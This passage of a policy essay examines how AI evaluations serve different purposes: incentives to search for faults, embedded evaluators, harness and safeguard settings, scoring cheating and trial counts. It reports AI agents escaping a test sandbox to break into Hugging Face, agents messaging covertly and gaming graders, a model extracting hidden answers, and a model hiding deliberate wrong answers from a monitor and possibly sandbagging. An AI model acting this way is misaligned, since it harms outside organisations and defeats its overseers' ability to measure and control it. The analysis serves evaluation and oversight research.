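This is less than the $1 million cost, so the developer does not search. The rule about delays was meant to protect the public, but the model goes on sale with the fault still in it.

The answer changes if an outsider, such as a customer or a government tester, would find the fault anyway with probability 0.75. The developer would then usually have to bear the $8 million whether it searched or not, so its own search adds that cost only in the remaining quarter of cases:

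0.2 × (10 − 8 × 0.25) = 1.6

Searching now pays. With these figures, it pays whenever the outsider's chance of finding the fault is above 0.375.

The calculation assumes that the developer's search always finds the fault and never raises a false alarm. If the search found the fault only half the time, the gain would be $0.8 million and the developer would again choose not to search. The calculation also assumes that the outsider finds the fault too late to save any of the $10 million, and that a delay costs the same whoever finds it.

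The example also assumes that the developer bears all the harm. If half the $10 million fell on strangers, such as the victims of an attack, the gain would be 0.2 × (5 − 2) = 0.6 million dollars, and the search would not be worthwhile even if an outsider would probably discover the fault. Finally, the example assumes that the developer cannot repair the fault in secret. If it could, it would search, gain the full $2 million benefit and tell nobody, so its engineers would learn something but nobody outside could hold the company to account.

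### How AI developers behave

Weak elicitation is the most convenient way to avoid a bad result, because the developer can still say that it ran the test. GPT-4 Turbo's gain from a better harness shows how much weak elicitation can lower a score. But a low score is poor evidence of motive, because the testers may have lacked skill or time rather than the wish to succeed. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, METR acknowledges that wider disclosure duties could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks.

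There is better evidence that developers want to control what others report. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, adds that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Protecting trade secrets can conflict with reporting risks, because the same fact about how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk.

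A company can have such control over a review without abusing it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But readers see only the reviews that a company doesn't veto, so even ten published reviews without redactions wouldn't show whether the company had blocked others.

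Restricted access also reduces what outsiders find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the investigation that followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Limits of this kind also weaken the developer's own reason to look for faults. In the invented example, cutting the outsider's chance of finding the fault from 0.75 to 0.25 would reduce the gain from the developer's own search from 1.6 to 0.8.

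Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, describes almost the opposite distortion. He thinks the incentives favour dramatic findings about what a model can do. Journalists like them, and so do developers, because a warning that a model could help hackers also advertises its skill. He observes that a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent makes almost as good a headline as a rate of 50 per cent, so evaluators are under pressure to show that a model can misbehave, when it would be more useful to know how often it does.

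Leicht also worries about findings that have no consequences. When he wrote, no jurisdiction made a release depend on evaluation results, and he feared that people would learn to ignore alarming reports if ordinary launches kept following them. He would like each evaluation to lead to a recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to a release without limits.

His argument and the invented example are compatible, because they concern different kinds of finding. A developer benefits from a finding that makes its model look powerful and delays nothing, so it will seek such findings out. A finding that makes the company look careless does it serious harm. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached its Critical threshold had both effects, because it brought restrictions on the model's use but also let customers know that the model was extremely good at hacking.

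The disclosures that laboratories made in 2026 are evidence against the gloomier view that penalties lead them to hide bad results. OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, disclosed that Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered the systems of real organisations. Neither company gained much from disclosing this, and such incidents can be expensive. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's Attorney General called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

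The victim of a break-in may disclose it first, however, so the developer may be choosing when to disclose rather than whether to. Disclosures that no outsider would have forced are more impressive. OpenAI reported that its monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate wrong answers once the model tried to hide them, and hardly anybody else could have run that experiment. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and that OpenAI found Claude 4 models weaker on some jailbreak tests. A company risks little by publishing a rival's faults, but each company had also agreed to let its rival publish what it found.

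These cases suggest that the calculation leaves something out, perhaps that many staff care about safety or that a reputation for candour has commercial value. But they don't show how often companies didn't search for problems at all.

### Duties to search and protection for those who report

The most direct remedy is to require the search, as European law does in broad terms. In the first version of the example, a full search leaves the developer $0.6 million worse off than no search, so it would comply if it were sure to be fined more than that for not searching. But suppose the developer can run a token search for $0.1 million that finds the fault one time in twenty. It would then be only $0.08 million worse off than with no search, and it could truthfully report that it searched. A duty to search therefore has to specify how thorough the search must be, for instance by setting the hours,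 the tools and the amount of further training. A regulator could also plant a known fault in a copy of the model and see whether the team finds it.

The developer has less reason to cheat in this way if an outsider would probably find the fault. If the outsider has a 0.75 chance of finding it, the full search leaves the developer $0.6 million better off, while the token search still loses a little money.

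Aviation instead makes reporting less risky. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report a safety problem to NASA, which does not license or punish them. NASA removes the names before it passes on the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the regulator learns of the violation some other way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

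The same idea would help the developer in the example. If reporting a fault reduced its cost from $8 million to $3 million, searching would gain the developer 0.2 × ($10 million − $3 million) = $1.4 million. Searching would then pay even if no outsider was looking, as it would at any cost below $5 million. But in AI, much of the cost of finding a fault comes from delaying the release, and that delay protects the public. A regulator can sensibly waive a fine for a developer that reports its own fault, but it can't let the developer sell the faulty model on time.

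Anonymity would also be harder to arrange. An anonymous report about a common aircraft could come from thousands of crews, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a description of the fault might identify the developer. According to PulseAugur's summary, one of METR's proposals would partly address this by having developers share sensitive findings with a government body, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary.

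Individual employees need protection too, because they may lose their jobs over disclosures that benefit the company. OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during outside safety work. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but expects them to make other staff more cautious with evaluators. Under a scheme like NASA's, employees would at least know in advance what they could report and to whom.

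### Government institutes without powers

A government institute that can test models but not punish their developers resembles the OECD's peer reviewers. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the institute would receive major new models before and after release and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

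The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. The tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the methods and results in November. Taxpayers paid for the institutes' work. Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's budget at about £100 million until 2030 and the American one's at $10 million for 2024–25.

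Because the institutes cannot fine anyone, a developer risks less by giving them access. The British institute's weekly work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent shows how much the engineers can learn as a result. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, so an institute has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. Araujo and colleagues report critics' concern that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality.

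Such an institute also changes the developer's calculation less than one might expect. If it reports a fault only to the developer, the developer learns something useful but faces no delay. In the example, searching was worthwhile because an outsider might discover the fault and cause a delay. The institute creates that risk only if it publishes its findings or passes them to somebody who can act on them.

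### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and internal use, read internal records and talk to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs. If the argument is right, embedded evaluators are more likely to find faults and can find them sooner.

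On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR's access is the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, study narrow questions and need approval to publish.

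On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will assess OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

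| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings on risk, with narrow redactions and no veto | Began by 15 October 2026 |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves | Under way in October 2026 |
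| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Its findings, after redaction | Announced in November 2026 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and staff | Two reports, after redaction | Four months, announced in November 2026 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Findings on released models only, after redaction | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
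| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Announced in November 2026 |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the November terms fall well short of it. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the radio network NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

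Apollo's terms limit the damage. As Zvi quotes them, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They don't reveal the missing evidence, but they give OpenAI slightly more reason not to withhold it.

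Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, while OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will also evaluate its models. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

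An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access. OpenAI chose its four assessors, approves the members of Transluce's team and can decline any request for more access. A nonprofit that wants to return next year has a reason to avoid a dispute with the company. Paying evaluators from a common fund and giving them a legal right of access would reduce this dependence more than refusing payment does.

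Most of METR's published reviews of Anthropic came from earlier or separate arrangements. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October and drew on training data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the study was separate from the embedded programme. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right decision.

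Those reviews suggest that access can serve both learning and accountability, since the company's staff could use the criticism and the public could read it. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and an updated one, because it expected the company to revise the report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

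OpenAI's programme leans further towards learning. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public will get a redacted version that omits models OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce has promised to report publicly which access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce's six-week assessment runs into January 2027, and Apollo's four-month assessment runs into the spring.

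## Test settings on which the purposes disagree

An evaluator with full access to a company's models still has to decide which harness to use, which safeguards to leave on, how to score a model that cheats, how many trials to run and when to test. A choice that suits one reader of the result can make the result nearly useless to another.

### The same harness or the best one

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

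The first figure comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The second comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models to preserve Astra's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. So the 62.7 per cent score compares Astra with other companies' models under the same conditions, while the 99.9 per cent score measures how well Astra plays with its maker's own tools. Memory made more difference than extra reasoning, since Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when its reasoning setting was "none".

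OpenAI had already noticed the effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with the two memory features on. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models use the settings it uses in its own products.

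That is good advice for a customer, who will use the product with those settings. It is less helpful for comparing companies, because if each developer uses its own harness, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the harness. Using the same harness for every model can also skew the comparison. OpenAI trains its models to draw on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of a rival's models.

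A regulator comparing companies therefore needs one harness, specified in advance. The release committee needs at least two, because customers will use the company's harness and a determined attacker will build the best one they can. The safety team wants to change one part of the harness at a time, because a 25-point rise is most useful to engineers when they know which setting caused it. The researcher wants to use the same harness for every model over several years, or to be able to rerun the old models when the harness changes.

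Comparisons with people also need matching conditions. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. In a third harness, where it could write and run code, it built its own maze solvers and planning tools. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its study had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

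Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced a figure. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

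Harnesses can also change the results of safety tests. Gringras scored 60,112 responses on four safety benchmarks. The harness that moved Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in opposite directions on sycophancy lowered the average score by 7.3 points, while the other two harnesses lowered it by less than one point. He recommends testing each combination of model and harness. A regulator who approved a harness because it made little difference on average could be badly wrong about a particular model.

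### Safeguards on or off

The 400-request test leaves the safeguards on, so it shows what a customer could get out of the product. A test with the safeguards off shows what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or had a reliable jailbreak.

The committee needs both results. A regulator needs the result with safeguards off if the law imposes a duty to assess dangerous capabilities, and the result with safeguards on if it imposes a duty to maintain effective safeguards. The safety team would rather remove one layer of safeguards at a time, as OpenAI did for the British testers of ChatGPT Agent. A researcher comparing what models can do usually wants safeguards off for all of them, because otherwise a cautious company's model looks less able than it is.

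Switching safeguards off also makes the test more dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit flaws in software, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) says it left out the classifiers that block risky cyber activity in its products because it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them pass.

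Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were trying to get the scoring program to pass them anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Benchmark designers like very hard tasks because such tasks leave room for better models to score higher, but an unsolvable task can lead a persistent model to look for another way to pass.

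The incident also shows how much a finding about behaviour can depend on the settings. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. A committee deciding whether to release a product would overestimate the risk to customers if it saw only the higher rate, while one deciding whether staff could safely use the bare model for research would underestimate the risk if it saw only the lower rate.

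OpenAI had been monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these evaluations. In late August, after studying the attack, it estimated that the monitoring system it was then using would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the system available in July would have worked. Better alarms might not have been enough, though. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

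To measure full capability, evaluators have to remove the protections that change a model's answers, such as refusal training and classifiers that block requests. They can keep the protections around the test, including isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop a run. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

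These pauses can distort the measurement. A stopped run is neither a success nor a failure, and if a model's most capable attempts set off the most alarms, the remaining attempts will understate what it can do. Protecting other people's computers matters more than avoiding this distortion, but the evaluators should report how many runs they stopped.

### How to score cheating

The agents in the July incident could work out the correct answers to their tasks by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI says its own version of the program did not check this. A cheated answer could therefore have earned full marks, and someone who saw only the score might have mistaken it for skill at the intended task.

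METR (2026) ran into a similar problem in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating attempts.

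| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range of METR's tasks |

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Sol would not need them under the first treatment but would under the other two. A compliance rule therefore has to fix the treatment before the test. Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable default, because the model did not do the task as set. But a developer could then benefit from a model that cheats, since the failures would keep the model below the limit, so the rule should also require the developer to report how often the model cheated.

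The release committee has to ask how the model cheated. A company that wants a program written gains nothing from a model that copies the expected answer, so cheating is a failure when the committee is judging usefulness. If the committee is worried about cyber attacks, it should treat a model's break-in to the scoring program as evidence of danger, because the model has demonstrated a relevant skill, but that isn't a reason to record the original task as solved.

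The safety team has little use for any of the three totals. It wants cheating attempts reported separately, with transcripts, so that engineers can fix the loophole and find out what prompted the model to use it. METR believes the task's wording and the harness's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. After the July incident, OpenAI began adding graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward the model for stopping or asking for clarification when a task is broken.

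The researcher needs cheating to count as failure, as it did when METR scored earlier models, because otherwise a change in scoring could look like a change in ability. Sol's cheating was not spread evenly over the tasks, so discarding the suspect attempts is less neutral than it sounds. Without them, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for measuring a model with a long horizon. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

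METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares them to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for somebody barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. An evaluator who has chosen a purpose knows which treatment to use, but nobody knows whether Sol could have solved the long tasks honestly. An evaluator who counts its attempts as failures or as successes is assuming an answer. A regulator who chose 11.3 hours for sound legal reasons would still have a poor estimate of what the model can do.

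METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, and it did not believe that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This approach was sensible, but the judgement is only as reliable as those scores. METR also warned the public not to treat its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

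Less dramatic scoring choices can also change a result. Gringras compared a language model's grading of refusals with a simple keyword search, and found that the search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions shifted safety scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks where he compared the two. A safety team that tracks changes from week to week can use a somewhat crude grader if it stays the same, but a regulator who has to defend an absolute score in court needs a more accurate one.

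### How many trials

Suppose a regulator wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. The regulator needs that chance to be below 5 per cent:

0.99<sup>298</sup> ≈ 0.0500 (just above 5 per cent)

0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.0495

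So the test needs 299 trials with no failures. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials, and the regulator has to choose between them before testing starts. If a developer could start with 299 trials and extend the test to 473 after one failure, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass about 7.6 per cent of the time.

A strict test of this kind also fails many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, would complete 299 trials without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. The regulator could fail fewer good systems by running more trials and allowing a few failures, but the developer or the taxpayer would have to pay for the extra trials.

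The trials must also be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task often aren't. If testers send 30 requests ten times each, they may have as few as 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

A failure rate of 1 per cent may be far too high for the release committee. If people send a deployed system a million harmful requests, that rate means 10,000 harmful answers. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 trials without a failure. The committee might accept a higher limit if each failure produces a clumsy phishing message, and insist on a much lower one if a failure could help somebody make a weapon.

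Interpreting a failure rate of zero also requires knowing the number of trials. OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0 per cent of cases in a test based on the Hugging Face incident. With no failures in 50 independent trials, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With none in 2,995, it would be below 0.1 per cent at the same confidence level.

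The safety team wants to know what causes failures, so it would learn almost nothing from 299 successes and more from a few different failures. If the engineers can read only ten more transcripts, they should prefer two stories, two requests in Welsh and a few other unusual requests to ten copies of one successful story. They also don't need a huge sample to find common faults, because a kind of failure that occurs in 5 per cent of requests has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 59 random trials.

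*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) defends small tests early in development, when each change tends to have a large effect and engineers can isolate faults more easily. It calls reading records of failures and sorting them into types usually the most important part of an evaluation. As the system matures, it recommends adding more structured tests and checks that old faults have not returned.

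The number of requests the researcher needs depends on the size of the effect she is looking for. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 90 and 93 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level, she would need separate random samples of about 1,350 requests for each of the two models, and the result would apply only to those models.

### When to test

A compliance test must cover the version the company releases and be finished by the legal deadline. If the testers finish ten days before the launch and the engineers retrain the model a week later, the transcripts come from a version that nobody will use. The release committee also wants to test the final version, but it needs the results early enough to postpone the launch. The simplest solution is to freeze the model before the committee's test and repeat the test if anyone changes the model, though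 engineers who still have fixes to make will dislike this.

The safety team wants to test throughout training, while it can still change almost anything. Apollo Research argued that the Hugging Face incident arose too early for a test of a finished model to catch it. Agents had found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet during training runs in May and June. A test scheduled just before a release would not have covered the research model most responsible.

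METR gives another reason to test during development. Sol's faults were fairly easy to see, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported them. If a later model showed far fewer faults, developers would need to know whether training had removed them or taught the model to hide them. METR says the usual pre-deployment test can't determine which happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

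Evaluations meant to add to general knowledge can be run late, within limits. METR warns that it may publish a model's time horizon some time after release or skip the model. A delay of a few months does little harm to a trend that covers several years, but old models can become unavailable. When METR (2026) moved to its larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others would have needed large changes to the harness.

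Slow evaluations are less useful to people who have to act. METR's November review questioned whether Anthropic's July models were still below the early warning threshold, using extensive private data that a hurried test could not have used. But the review came almost four months later, too late to serve as an early warning. A regulator or a release committee would sometimes be better off with a rougher answer in July.

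The table gives the settings that each purpose usually calls for.

| Setting | Oversight and compliance | Merit and worth | Improvement | Knowledge development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Named in advance; the same for all companies when comparing them | The customer's harness for benefits; the best an attacker could build for dangers | Several, changing one part at a time | The same across models and years, or old models run again |
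| Safeguards | On or off, depending on the legal duty | Off to judge capability; on to judge the product | One layer off at a time | The same for all models; usually off when measuring capability |
| Cheating | Treatment fixed in advance; frequency reported | Failure at useful work; possible evidence of a dangerous skill | A separate category, with transcripts | The treatment used for earlier models, with the alternatives also published |
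| Trials | A fixed number and pass rule, such as 299 without a failure for a 1% limit | Enough to rule out failures at a rate that would cause unacceptable harm | A few varied failures | Enough to detect the expected effect, across many tasks and models |
| Timing | On the released version, by the legal deadline | On the final version, with time to postpone the launch | Throughout development | Later if necessary, while old models are still available |

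## Choosing purposes and planning an evaluation

A planner who knows the purpose of an evaluation can work out which harness, scoring rule and date it needs. Often, though, the planner starts with no settled purpose, only a launch date, a budget and four people who each want the 400-request test for their own reasons. Policy researchers have developed planning tools for this situation, and most take little more than a few meetings.

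### Who will decide what

In utilisation-focused evaluation, which Michael Quinn Patton developed, an evaluation succeeds if particular people use it as they intended, so the planner begins by finding those people. In *Intended Uses of Findings*, Patton (2008) compares people who wait for the results before thinking about how to use them to a couple he met at the rim of the Grand Canyon. The couple wanted to hike to the bottom for a few days, but they could only take a short day hike because hikers have to apply for a permit four months ahead.

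He would have the planner ask which decision the evaluation should influence, who will make it and when, what else will affect it, and how much the findings are likely to matter. The release committee might answer that it will decide on 1 March, that a rival's launch in February will put pressure on it, and that a poor score could delay the launch by a month at most. The planner would then know that she needs results by February and that nobody is considering cancelling the model.

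The *Utilization-Focused Evaluation (U-FE) Checklist* (Patton, 2002) also recommends a rehearsal with invented findings before data collection. The planner could show the committee four made-up reports, with refusal rates of 70, 88, 92 and 97 per cent, and ask what the members would do after each. If they would launch after all four, the test cannot affect the launch. If they would accept 92 per cent only when none of the harmful answers contains working ransomware, somebody will have to run the code, and the planner still has time to arrange that. After the rehearsal, the users decide whether the evaluation is worth its likely cost.

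People may promise to act on a bad score and then launch anyway, but a written record of their answers lets others see that they changed their minds. A more serious weakness is that the people who decide are seldom the ones an attack would harm. Patton wants planners to ensure that important groups are represented among the intended users, and to consider what happens if they leave one out. Here, the obvious missing group would be victims of phishing.

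### From a finding to an action

A theory of change is a written account of how an activity should produce its effect, including the assumption behind each step. In a later version of Patton's steps, listed by BetterEvaluation, the planner settles the theory of change before negotiating the methods. Patton's theory of change describes the programme being evaluated, but a planner can also write one for the evaluation itself.

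For the safety team, the testers might send the engineers the transcripts of the harmful answers. The engineers would then find a pattern, trace it to the training data and retrain the model, and customers would get the repaired version. This plan fails at the first step if an outside contractor holds the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, and at the last step if the developer freezes the model before the engineers have finished. For the regulator, the weak step is usually legal. An official who learns that the test was poor can do little if the law only requires the developer to publish a summary.

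What Works Scotland's *Evaluability Assessment* recommends working out the theory with the policymakers and practitioners involved instead of relying on documents. For example, an engineer who knows when the model will actually be frozen could keep the planner from designing a test around an inaccurate official schedule.

Researchers at RAND apply similar reasoning to evaluations for governments. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Wei advises evaluators to test capabilities that policymakers care about and can act on, for instance through export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. He also wants them to connect each score to a model of the risk and a possible response, because a busy official may have only a minute to read the summary. He accepts that this approach may lead evaluators to test something other than the most worrying capability. This is a drawback because no law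 may yet cover a new danger, although Wei also allows evaluators to propose new measures.

### Whether the question has an answer

Joseph Wholey developed evaluability assessment in the 1970s to find out whether a programme was ready for evaluation. Evaluators of the large American social programmes of the 1960s had often produced findings that nobody could use. *Evaluability Assessment* (Trevisan and Huang, 2003) explains that programmes had unmeasurable goals, and that it was sometimes hard even to identify the official in charge. An assessment team reads the programme's documents, interviews the people involved and judges whether the activities could plausibly produce the intended results. It may then recommend a full evaluation, changes to the programme or no further action.

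Their example is the Georgia Research Alliance, which invested in university research to help the state's economy. Interviews showed that the universities wanted more research while businesses wanted products to sell. Significant results also took 7 to 15 years to appear. The team therefore proposed a periodic assessment for the managers and a separate, comprehensive evaluation for policymakers.

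According to Public Health Ontario's *Focus on Evaluability Assessment*, a programme is ready for an outcome evaluation if people agree on clear and plausible goals, the data are accessible, and the evaluation's users agree on what they need to know and will act on the results. Before a release, the question "Will these safeguards prevent cyber crime?" fails this check because the data do not exist yet. The question "Does the final product refuse at least 92 per cent of requests like those our red team has collected?" passes if the testers can get the final version with its filters.

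A larger test might not establish that a frontier model lacks a dangerous skill, because the model could be hiding it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such covert sandbagging in Astra. A planner who recognises this limit early can spend the money on safeguards instead.

Agencies have used the method sparingly since the early 1980s, perhaps because its main supporters left the federal government. Trevisan and Huang describe teams of seven to nine people and warn that the work can take a long time, but a developer with twelve weeks until launch can spend an afternoon checking the four conditions with the four users.

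### Ranking the purposes

Patton describes a dispute over priorities in Hawaii, where a school programme put three teachers in charge of two classes. The state hired evaluators to help decide whether to keep it. One team gathered the evidence for keeping the programme and another the evidence for ending it. Many of the people they met instead wanted advice on making the programme cheaper and better, and two of the evaluators came to think a choice between saving and scrapping it was too crude. The director kept to the original question because the legislators, the school board and the superintendent had to answer it, and they then ended the programme.

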